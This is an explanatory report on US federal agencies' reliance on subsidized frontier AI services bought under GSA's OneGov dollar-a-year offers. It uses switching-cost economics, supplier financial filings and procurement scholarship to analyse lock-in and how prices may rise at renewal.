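# Public agencies' dependence on subsidized AI services, and what protects them when prices rise

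## The dollar-a-year AI offers and how agencies buy AI

In August 2025, US federal agencies began to get leading commercial AI systems for a dollar or less per agency. The prices came from OneGov, a program of government-wide discount agreements with technology suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had started the program that April. The suppliers offered these temporary promotional prices, far below their normal rates, to win users. In autumn 2026 the first of the offers expired, and usage-based pricing began to replace them. By then several million federal employees had access to the tools, and at least one office had tried using them to make up for missing staff. What happens to a public function that relies on such a service when the price changes?

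### What an agency buys

A frontier AI service gives customers access to one of the most advanced AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The supplier or a cloud company runs the model in its data centers. The agency connects remotely and has no copy of the model, so it loses access when the contract ends. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and keep running it.

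Most office workers use these services through a chat window, which suppliers usually sell by the seat. Seat pricing is a fixed charge per user, regardless of how much they use the service. Anthropic lists Claude for Government, its high-security version, at $60 per seat per month, with usage limits but no extra charges. At that list price (the published price before any discount), an agency with 10,000 seats would owe $7.2 million a year and would know the figure in advance.

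An agency that wants a model inside its own software, say to sort incoming applications, buys programming access instead. Its software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the supplier bills by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. This is called consumption-based pricing, and the rate is usually set per million tokens. Suppliers also combine per-seat and per-token pricing. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial product, costs $20 per seat per month plus a charge for the tokens each user consumes.

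Consumption-based pricing shifts the risk of heavy use to the buyer from the supplier, who carries it under seat pricing. That risk grows with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching files, writing code or filling in forms. Each step consumes tokens, even when nobody is monitoring the agent. GSA's purchasing guide *Buy SI*, named for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, warns buyers that usage costs "can grow quickly" without monitoring and advises them to set limits. Suppliers have also adapted their billing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, agencies buy usage of the company's agents in fixed increments under a hard cap, which lets a program office tie the bill to the funds it has.

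### Who does the buying

GSA negotiates the OneGov discounts but does not pay for other agencies' orders. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* describes the aim as having the federal government act as one buyer for common technology. GSA agrees on a price and standard terms with the supplier, and the product goes onto the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Many of the early offers reached the Schedule through a reseller, most often Carahsoft, a large distributor of government technology.

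An agency's contracting office then places an order. Even when the price is one dollar, agencies must still obtain quotes and document competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. Security staff must also approve the product, normally based on an authorization from FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services. Technology leaders tend to decide whether to sign up. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) asked each agency's chief information officer or chief AI officer to get in touch.

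Each agency pays for AI from its own budget. Under OpenAI's current terms, *A new offer for US government organizations*, each agency "places and funds its own order". So the body that secures the discount is generally not the one that has to pay the higher price when the discount ends.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, objected to the split for a different reason. He argued that a general statement of work for the whole government cannot fit a particular agency's needs, and that an agency needs its own power to enforce a contract. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports his comments and GSA's response that it settles prices and terms up front, while agencies still work directly with suppliers on implementation and support.

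The Defense Department has also bought its own frontier AI, contracting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 for national security work (Government Executive, 2025). Anthropic said its agreement was worth up to $200 million, far more than the dollar-a-year offers.

### The offers of 2025

Between August and November 2025 GSA announced arrangements with seven AI suppliers.

| Supplier | Product | Price | Announced | Original end date |
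|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 6 August 2025 | One year as announced; 30 September 2026 in the order terms |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | 12 August 2025 | 10 August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 21 August 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free for up to 12 months, G5 customers only | 2 September 2025 | Sign-up open through September 2026 |
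| Meta | Llama open-weight models | Already free | 22 September 2025 | None |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per organization | 25 September 2025 | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 19 November 2025 | 18 months as announced; 31 March 2027 in GSA's list |

Unlike the other offers, Meta's had no promotional price to expire, because Meta already gave Llama away and GSA only checked that the models met federal requirements (GSA, 2025). GSA limited free Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, to agencies on G5, a government license with advanced security features. Agencies on the lesser G3 license could upgrade at a 70% discount, so they had to pay for the upgrade to get the free assistant.

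The others competed to offer the lowest price. GSA advertised xAI's price of 42 cents as the lowest so far and its term as the longest (GSA, 2025). Within two months, Perplexity was charging 25 cents (GSA, 2025). Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine on several companies' models, was also the first AI platform to sell through the catalogue without a reseller.

Price changes reach agencies at different times, even among customers of the same supplier, because some offers run from the date an agency signs up. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* set an order term of 14 August 2025 to 30 September 2026 regardless of when the customer started, so an agency that joined in June 2026 had about four months. Google's 47 cents bought one year of service, and the offer was to stay open through 2026, as FedScoop reported, so an agency ordering late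 could have kept the price well into 2027. Microsoft let agencies opt in until September 2026 and gave them up to twelve free months after they did.

GSA also changed the end dates of some offers. It extended Claude's from 10 August to 30 September 2026. It shortened Gemini's from December to September 2026, then extended it to February 2027. GSA officials told FedScoop that they had deliberately put time limits on the early deals to lower the barrier to entry. By the end of 2025, though, GSA was asking suppliers for offers valid through at least September 2027, which was later than the original end date of any offer at a dollar or less.

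### Per agency or per user

Accounts of the Anthropic deal differ on what the $1 covered. GSA (2025) announced "Access for $1 Per Agency". Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) gave the price as $1 without specifying a unit. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a list dated 7 May, listed both Claude and ChatGPT at "$1 per User". By August, GSA had changed the ChatGPT entry to "per agency" but not the Claude entry. Anthropic's answers to public sector customers give the price as "$1/month".

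Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* lists the price as "$1 per agency (unlimited seats)", and the reseller's purchase guide, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, lists it per organization. These are the documents closest to the sale, so "per user" looks like a mistake that GSA fixed in one entry and missed in the other.

Charging a dollar per user instead of a dollar per agency would hardly have affected the budget. An agency of 10,000 people would have paid $10,000 instead of $7.2 million. But with a per-agency price, adding users costs nothing, so nobody in the agency has to decide who needs a seat, and the easy course is to switch the service on for everyone.

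The dollar-a-year offers did not include everything the suppliers sold. Carahsoft's terms for Claude covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, not Anthropic's larger ones, although GSA had spoken of the "most advanced" American models. The ChatGPT offer, as GSA announced it, included 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models, after which agencies could buy more in credit packs. The xAI agreement let agencies upgrade to Grok subscriptions with higher usage limits. Some agencies could therefore face usage-based charges well before the promotional year ended.

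GSA (2025) described the Gemini package as broader, with ready-made agents for research and idea generation and the option for federal workers to build their own. An agency that used these agents would have to replace more than a chat window when the term ended.

### States and other governments

The dollar offers covered only the federal government. Anthropic told states, localities and defense contractors that they would pay standard prices. Some states had already run trials of AI tools. OpenAI cites a Pennsylvania pilot in which employees using ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and a 12-week pilot at North Carolina's Department of State Treasurer in which 85% of participants reported a positive experience. OpenAI quoted these results to promote its own product, and a good experience in a short trial is weak evidence of what a state would pay to keep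 the tool.

The discounts that followed the dollar offers are open to more governments. GSA now lists 50% off OpenAI's tokens until December 2028 and 40% off Anthropic's until January 2029, and state, local, territorial and tribal governments can get both. Those governments start by paying a discounted price for usage, without first getting the nearly free year.

Governments can also get free access to AI without any procurement process. *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, by the Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public procurement, draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It found that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf licenses, increasingly through a central office. They also get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software they already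 have. The terms of these arrangements are harder to find than a OneGov price, since there may be no contract to publish. The value of signed contracts is also rising. UK government contracts for AI projects had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024.

### How much the government spends

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), covers 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. The government had obligated, or committed itself to spend, $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their potential value, the most they could come to, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of that, or 98.9%, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for $138 million, and NASA for $45 million.

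These totals depend considerably on the method. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" misses AI features inside ordinary software licenses and catches large contracts in which AI is only one component. The same researchers had found $675 million obligated from January 2022 to September 2023, while Open Contracting Partnership gives $5.6 billion in federal commitments between 2022 and 2024. The periods differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

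Spending is a poor measure of how much agencies rely on subsidized AI. A one-dollar order for ChatGPT adds one dollar to total spending even if a whole department uses it every day.

The claimed savings need similar care. In September 2026 GSA put the savings from OneGov's AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, which is more than the maximum value of all the non-Defense contracts in the Brookings data, roughly $1.1 billion. The two figures measure different things, and OneGov's AI savings may include products that the contract search missed. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the saving is the normal price of seats that agencies would not otherwise have bought. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, told FedScoop that a deal is good only if the agency gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay.

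### Access and use

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told a conference that agencies had placed more than 120 orders against the OneGov AI offers. She said the orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026) names the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State among the buyers. By September, GSA put the figure at roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

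Both numbers are counts of people who had access to the tool. They are also larger than the workforce the first offer was aimed at, the civilian executive branch, which Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1* put at just over two million people. They must therefore include people outside that workforce, or count some people more than once because their agency ordered several products.

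Figures for actual use are scarcer, and they don't cover the same users as the offers. An OpenAI spokesperson claimed a combined total of more than a million users across federal, state and local government, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that 1.5 million of the Defense Department's about 3.5 million personnel, roughly 43%, were using AI. This gives some idea of how far use can trail headcount even where leaders push for adoption, although it is not a OneGov figure. User counts also don't show dependence, because someone who asks for a summary once a month counts the same as someone who drafts every letter with the tool.

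HHS is an example of how access can begin to turn into dependence. It was the first agency to take OpenAI's dollar offer, and its leaders made ChatGPT available to everyone in the department, citing a presidential instruction that employees who could benefit from frontier models should have them. Over roughly the same period, the department moved to restructure its bureaus and dismiss thousands of employees. Its Office for Civil Rights, which investigates complaints about discrimination and medical privacy, then disclosed pilots of ChatGPT and Copilot, which FedScoop reported were meant to address a staff shortage. If the office came to rely on these tools for its ordinary caseload, it could not simply drop them when the price rose, because the people who might have done the work by hand would no longer be there.

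## Why suppliers sell below cost and when they can raise prices later

An agency is worth more to a supplier if it cannot easily drop the service. Suppliers know this before they sign the first contract, so they have a reason to win the agency with a low opening price. Economists have worked out how low that price should go and how far the supplier can raise it later. Both depend mostly on the switching cost, which is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change suppliers, such as the work of retraining staff.

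### The two-period model

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the basic model in the 1980s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the large literature that grew out of it.

Suppose several suppliers offer equally good services, and each spends c to serve one user for a year. A buyer who changes supplier after the first year bears a switching cost s. A dollar received in the second year is worth d dollars today, where the discount factor d is slightly below one. Nobody can commit in the first year to a price for the second.

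In the second year, a rival will serve the buyer for as little as c, but switching costs the buyer a further s. The current supplier can therefore charge up to c + s without losing the buyer, and at that price it earns a margin of s.

In the first year, suppliers expect each buyer they win to bring in that margin, s, the next year, which is worth d·s today. Competition for buyers lowers the opening price to c − d·s, so suppliers give up all of that future profit in advance.

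If a service costs $200 per user a year to supply, the switching cost is $150 and the discount factor is 0.9, the opening price is $200 − 0.9 × $150, or $65. The second price is $200 + $150, or $350.

| Case | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Cost in year 2 | Total paid, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $200 | $200 | $200 | $380 |
| Switching cost of $150 | $65 | $350 | $200 | $380 |
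| Switching cost of $150, and cost falls | $65 | $190 | $40 | $236 |

In this simple case, the price rises more than fivefold for the buyer in the second row, but the buyer pays the same total over the two years as it would have without lock-in. Economists call this pattern of low prices followed by high ones "bargains then ripoffs". Farrell and Klemperer describe suppliers as competing for the market instead of within it, and argue that such competition can be an adequate substitute for ordinary competition and is sometimes fiercer.

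The last row matters more for AI, where costs have been falling quickly. Lock-in lets a supplier charge more than its cost, but the price can still fall when the cost does. If the cost of serving a user drops from $200 to $40, the second price is $40 + $150, or $190. The agency is still paying $150 more than a rival would need to charge. But because $190 is below the original cost, an agency that compares it with the old list price might wrongly conclude that it had escaped lock-in.

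The cost in this comparison has to be the full amount an equally good rival would need to charge to serve the buyer, including enough to keep developing its models. A supplier that charges much more than it spends on electricity and chips may only be covering research costs that every competitor also has. An agency can't observe a rival's costs, but it can ask what the same supplier, or a comparable one, would charge a new customer of the agency's size.

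The dollar offers are at the limit of what the model covers. With a cost of $200 and a discount factor of 0.9, suppliers would bid the opening price down to about zero if the switching cost were $222. If it were $300, they would want to charge minus $70, in effect paying agencies to take the service. If they can't go below zero, the agency pays nothing in the first year and $500 in the second, a total of $450 in today's money instead of $380. The early discount then no longer fully offsets the later markup, unless suppliers return the difference in some other form, such as xAI's longer term or Google's ready-made agents.

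### When the buyer loses

The total in the table comes out even only if the buyer knows its switching cost, plans over both years and always has a rival supplier to turn to. Public agencies often don't meet these conditions.

An agency that underestimates its switching cost can pick the wrong offer. Suppose one supplier sells a fully portable service for $200 a year, which totals $380 over two years in today's money. Another charges $120 in the first year for a service that will cost $150 to leave. If the agency guesses that leaving will cost only $50, it expects to pay $250 in the second year and $345 in total, so it thinks the second offer is cheaper. It will actually pay $350 in the second year and $435 in total, $55 more than for the portable service. The second supplier would have had to cut its first-year price to $65 to match the portable service's total, but it could charge more because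 the agency underestimated the cost of leaving. This mistake is easy to make early, when an agency has only a few chat users and has not yet built anything on the service.

Annual budgets cause trouble even for an agency that guesses correctly. In the example, an agency with 10,000 users pays $650,000 in the first year and $3.5 million in the second, but its first annual budget includes only the first amount. The agency may have received fair value over the two years, but it still has to find another $2.85 million in the second year, probably from another program, because nobody set aside the earlier saving.

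The savings and the later bill can also fall to different people, since GSA reports the savings and the agencies pay. A technology leader who signed up in 2025 may have left the job before the renewal. The early discount only makes up for the later high price if the same budget gets both, and an official responsible only for the first year will tend to prefer a deep discount to a moderate one with a limit on the renewal price.

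The buyer is worst off if the rivals leave. The $350 ceiling exists because a competitor would serve the agency for $200. Without that competitor, the ceiling is whatever it would cost the agency to get the work done another way, which could be far higher if it has already let go of the staff who did it. Even a rival that stays in business might stop selling to government or lack the security approval the agency requires. Very low prices can also drive out competitors that cannot afford to match them, a possibility that competition law addresses separately.

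### Do switching costs raise prices in general?

The two-period model has a first year in which every customer is new and a second in which every customer is locked in. Real suppliers have both kinds at once. A supplier that must charge everyone the same price can either raise it to earn more from locked-in customers, which economists call harvesting, or lower it to win new customers who will be profitable later, which they call investment.

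The traditional view, which Farrell and Klemperer's survey supports, is that the incentive to harvest locked-in customers usually outweighs the incentive to discount for new ones, so switching costs raise average prices. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dube, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) challenged this view with a model in which products differ, many types of consumer buy repeatedly, and lock-in is imperfect, so some customers switch. In that model, adding switching costs could lower long-run prices. The published version fits the model to data on frequently bought packaged goods, where shoppers tend to stay with the brand they bought last time, and treats this inertia as a psychological switching cost.

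Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that the finding is fairly general, as long as the switching cost is low and the competitors are evenly matched. For example, with two suppliers and one customer, a small switching cost lets the customer's current supplier charge slightly more and forces the other to charge slightly less, so the average price hardly changes. But both suppliers now want the customer for next year's sales as well as this year's, which pushes both prices down.

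*Re-examining the effects of switching costs*, which allows for switching costs of almost any size, finds that lock-in makes markets more competitive in the long run unless buyers are much more patient than suppliers, because a supplier gains far more from locking a buyer in than the buyer gains from avoiding it. An agency's short budget horizon could therefore help keep average prices low, since short-sighted buyers respond strongly to price cuts and suppliers compete harder for them, although this would be of little help to an agency already locked in.

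Fabra and Garcia find in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* that the effect of switching costs depends on how evenly matched the suppliers are. When one supplier dominates, switching costs slow the decline in average prices, and if the imbalance is large enough they also raise current prices. As the suppliers become more equal, competition intensifies and switching costs lower prices. Fabra and Garcia conclude that policymakers should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets. The $190 price in the worked example illustrates the slower decline, because buyers see prices fall but don't see how much further they could have fallen.

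Toll-free telephone service, a market more like government contracting than groceries are, provides good evidence that switching costs can keep prices up. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard studied an American reform that let businesses keep their 800 numbers when they changed phone company. Before the reform, switching meant losing a number they had already printed on their materials. AT&T and MCI cut their prices after the reform, so the switching cost had been keeping them up. Prices fell even though the market was growing fast, which should have made new customers especially attractive, and even though the companies charged old and new customers the same price. They fell most on larger contracts, which Viard interprets as a sign that bigger users had been more locked in.

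These results disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different conditions. Cabral and Dube et al. deal with small or moderate switching costs and reasonably balanced competition, while Viard's phone companies had customers for whom moving was expensive. An agency that uses a chat window for summaries probably has switching costs closer to the grocery shopper's, while one that has built its case handling around a particular model is probably closer to the business with the 800 number. Nobody has measured this for AI in government.

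Pricing also depends on whether suppliers can charge existing customers a different price from new ones. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, a study of how these assumptions affect the results, notes that a supplier able to do this can compete hard for other companies' customers without giving up profit on its own. Published token prices apply to everyone, and the discounts that GSA lists in 2026 are open to governments that never had a dollar offer, so a supplier cannot use either to single out the agencies it has locked in. But it has more freedom to do so when it negotiates a large contract with one department. The two-period model fits that case better, and the department's price could rise even while the market-wide average fell.

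### Three meanings of "subsidy"

People who call an AI service subsidized may mean any of three things. The supplier may be offering an introductory discount from its list price. It may be charging less than it costs to serve the user, so that each additional request loses money. Or it may be losing money overall, after counting research, staff and the training of new models, with investors covering the shortfall.

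A supplier could sell at half its list price and still earn a profit on every user. It could also profit on every user and still lose billions because it spends more than that profit on its next model. The source of the loss matters when an agency renews its contract. A supplier that loses money on every request must eventually raise the price, restrict use or find a cheaper way to run the model, but one that profits on each request and loses money on research can reduce its losses by selling more at the same price.

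The dollar offers were plainly introductory discounts, but until October 2026 outsiders had little information about whether they were below the cost of providing the service. Before Anthropic published its accounts, *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the technology consultancy Forrester, claimed that AI usage was "still partially subsidized" and predicted that investors' scrutiny would end the subsidy. Anthropic then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must submit before selling shares to the public.

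### What the accounts establish

On average, Anthropic charges its customers much more than it costs to serve them. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That leaves a margin of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

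Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in half a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Roughly $6.5 billion of that went to purposes other than serving customers, largely developing new models. Anthropic's financial position is much weaker when measured against all of its computing costs than against the cost of serving customers alone, and by that broader measure it has changed from quarter to quarter.

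| 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | About $9.8 billion | About $1.70 | Loss of $567 million |

The second-quarter ratio comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The first-quarter computing cost is the half-year total minus the second-quarter cost. The third-quarter cost is based on the 77% increase that *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports for that quarter, when revenue grew by 47%.

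Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and it recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

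The far larger net loss, $104.0 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of it to convertible notes and similar contracts, which will turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Tully found that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

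Anthropic as a whole was close to breaking even in 2026, but not when it made its dollar offer. In the last quarter of 2025 it was still taking in less than 70 cents for every dollar of infrastructure cost, and investors were covering the gap.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are a clearer case of investor-funded losses. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made these figures public and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, but that includes research and everything else the company does, so it doesn't mean OpenAI lost money on each request. Google and Microsoft have highly profitable businesses outside AI, so they could sustain a very low price for agencies without raising money from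 investors.

Some suppliers may still be selling below the cost of serving. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an investment analysts' note, argues that the lowest prices in the market are below that cost and that private lenders fund the difference. This is compatible with Anthropic's 85%, because PitchBook is describing the cheapest offers and Anthropic charges more. An agency that picks the cheapest supplier at renewal could therefore end up with another temporary price.

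### What a government seat costs to serve

None of these averages shows the cost of serving an agency's seat. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by use, so some flat-rate seats could lose money even in a business that is very profitable on average.

As a rough estimate, if serving a government user took 15% of list price, Anthropic's average, a $60 monthly seat would cost about $9 a month to serve, and 10,000 active users would cost about $1.1 million a year. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because high-security hosting adds cost and unused seats cost almost nothing. Any plausible figure is still far above one dollar, so the offers were below serving cost wherever more than a few people used them. The discounted token prices that followed would be well above serving cost at the average margin, since a 40% discount leaves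 60 cents of each list-price dollar and serving takes about 15 cents.

To do better than this, outsiders would need figures that Anthropic has not published. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it does not disclose how many tokens it processes, or its revenue and cost per token. It also does not disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use. They note that oil and gas producers must report their output, average selling price and average production cost. They want similar reporting for AI, with a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies. Procurement officers could use these figures too, because the cost per token may be the closest buyers get to seeing c.

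Even with those numbers, the cost of serving an agency would vary with the supplier's spare computing capacity. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. A supplier with spare capacity can serve one more agency at very little cost, so a very low price can make sense. When capacity is short, the supplier may have to rent computers to serve that agency, at the high short-term rates that hurt Anthropic's third quarter. By then the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure.

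Those commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to earn more from customers who can't leave, but also a strong reason to cut prices if it has capacity to fill. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, and suggests that cheaper competitors may be part of the reason. This suggests that Anthropic was not raising prices for its customers generally, although the total covers all customers and some may still have paid more.

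Anthropic's customers can also leave it more easily than it can leave its suppliers. Herrera and Kahn found that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that the company has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. These contracts offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a minimum spend. An agency that signs one gets some certainty about price but takes on a new switching cost, because it owes the minimum even if it moves to another supplier.

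### Other reasons to charge a dollar

A supplier might offer a $1 price without planning to exploit anyone. An agency can hardly judge an AI tool until its staff try it on their own work, and a nominal price lets them do that without first having to fight for funding. The supplier learns what government users need, including which security rules get in the way. It can learn this from support requests and usage patterns without training models on agency data. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default.

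Selling to agencies below cost can also help a supplier's reputation. Shadid (2025), in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, suggests that federal use works as an official seal of approval that a supplier can show to banks and hospitals. If so, the supplier may recover the cost of the offer from other customers and never need to raise the agency's price. Shadid also considers goodwill and government pressure, but thinks these explanations don't go far enough. He expects agencies to reorganize their work around the tools and points to the data company Palantir, which began with small pilots and later won a ten-year Army contract worth about $10 billion.

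The Palantir comparison also shows that a supplier can earn its money back without raising the price. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% as of September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending, on average, around nine times as much as a year earlier. A supplier that expects even a fraction of that growth from an agency has a good reason to give away the first year and then charge everyone the same fair price per token. The agency would face a much larger bill even though the supplier added no extra margin for lock-in, so it would need to control its usage more than it would need the ability to switch suppliers.

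A supplier can have all of these motives at once, and each can produce the same low opening price, but they lead to different renewal prices. A supplier that only wanted a trial or a reference customer has no reason to charge a returning agency more than a new one, but a supplier relying on lock-in does, provided it can tell returning agencies from new ones and the agency has not secured the later price in advance.

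## How an agency comes to depend on an AI service

An agency's switching cost builds up over months, mostly through small choices that nobody thinks of as purchases. Some of the cost comes from dependence on one supplier, and competition from rivals limits how far that supplier can raise its price. The rest comes from dependence on AI in general, where the agency could easily change suppliers but could no longer do the work without AI. Competition gives little protection against this second kind of dependence if every supplier raises its price at once, for example because they have stopped selling below cost.

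### From first trial to reliance

In a hypothetical office of 40 people who decide benefit appeals, inside an agency of 10,000, a few caseworkers start using a chat tool to summarize files. In the first month they would lose almost nothing by stopping, but the low price can already reduce scrutiny. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, found that spending thresholds let staff acquire free or very cheap AI without the checks that normally come with a purchase. Federal agencies have to document competition even for a one-dollar order, but they have little reason to ask what leaving the service will cost when the order is that small.

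By the third month the caseworkers have a chat history and a set of stored projects, which are folders of documents and instructions that the model reads each time. If the agency changes supplier, each user has to copy or recreate this material. Some of it may also be official records, which federal law requires agencies to preserve. A chat that shaped an appeal decision could count, so the records staff must export it before the account closes. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* raises related concerns about freedom-of-information and privacy law when AI companies hold agency information. These duties apply with any supplier, but the agency has to export its records each time it changes supplier.

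By the sixth month the office shares a set of prompts, the written instructions it gives the model. Staff have adjusted them by trial and error until the model drafts letters in the form the office wants. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so staff would have to test them all again if the office switched. Staff have also learned where the buttons are, which helps only with this product, though they can use what they know about checking a summary against the file with any product.

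Around the end of the first year, the office sets up an agent that opens a claimant's file, looks for missing documents and drafts a letter asking for them. The agent reaches the case system through a connector, a software link between the AI service and the agency's systems. InnovateUS's *How Governments Are Buying AI Now* (2026), a workshop for public officials, lists agents, memory and workflows that cannot move to another service as lock-in risks. Technical standards can reduce the work of switching services, but without them the IT department has to rebuild and retest each agent.

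An agency that gains more from an AI service will usually have more to rebuild if it stops using the service. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a 2025 paper on a six-month randomized trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 office workers, notes that larger productivity gains often require an organization to redesign its processes and move responsibilities between people. An office that uses AI only to summarize files can give it up easily, but it has probably gained little.

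A replacement service also needs security approval, which takes staff time and can narrow the choice. Ask Sage, a competing AI company, filed a protest against the OneGov deals, claiming that some of the services on offer lacked the required FedRAMP authorization, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the claim. If the claim was right, some of those services were not real alternatives for agencies with sensitive work.

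In the second year, two experienced caseworkers retire and the agency does not replace them, because the office is keeping up. Newer staff have learned the job using the AI tool. The office could still change supplier, but it might no longer be able to clear its caseload without such a tool.

| What builds up | Who bears the cost of losing it | Measurable? | Ties the agency to |
|---|---|---|---|
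| Stored projects and chat history | Individual users | Partly, by counting projects | One supplier |
| Tuned prompts | The office that wrote them | Yes, in hours of retesting | One model |
| Agents and connectors | IT department | Yes, in hours of rebuilding | Mostly one supplier |
| Security authorization | Security staff | Yes, in hours and months of delay | Suppliers that already have it |
| Records duties | Records staff | Yes, in hours of exporting and checking | One supplier, if export is difficult |
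| Training and habit | All users and their managers | Training yes, habit hardly | Partly one supplier, partly AI |
| Loss of people who can work unaided | The office, and the public it serves | Only by testing staff without AI | AI in general |

### Tillipman's argument

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued in March 2026 that agencies were taking on costs they did not see. In her paper, she treats the OneGov prices as loss leaders, meaning products sold at a loss to bring in customers. She argues that the nominal price makes the deal "sound exciting and low risk" (quoted in FedScoop), while the costs of running the service and depending on it come later. She compared the promotional prices with resellers' published prices and found that the gap could be substantial, but most renewal terms were not public.

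Tillipman expects the deals to create behavioral lock-in, though she doubts they create much technical lock-in to a single product. In behavioral lock-in, people stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance, and the organization then arranges its work around the tool and lets its own capacity decline. When the promotional price ends, the agency must pay for a replacement and undo months of dependence. At a webinar in August 2026, she said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account with her projects in it.

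She concluded that an agency has the most bargaining power before it adopts the service. A supplier has little reason to grant exit rights to a customer that already depends on it. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", she wrote, and she urged agencies to use the promotional period to secure terms and build the ability to leave.

She proposes safeguards at three levels. In the contract, the agency should obtain a binding price for the period after the promotion. In its operations, it should set limits on pilots and track how dependent it is becoming. For the whole program, GSA should require suppliers to disclose their terms for the full life of the service, in a uniform public format, as a condition of taking part in OneGov. To track its dependence, an agency would need to know how many agents it runs and which tasks its staff can still do without them.

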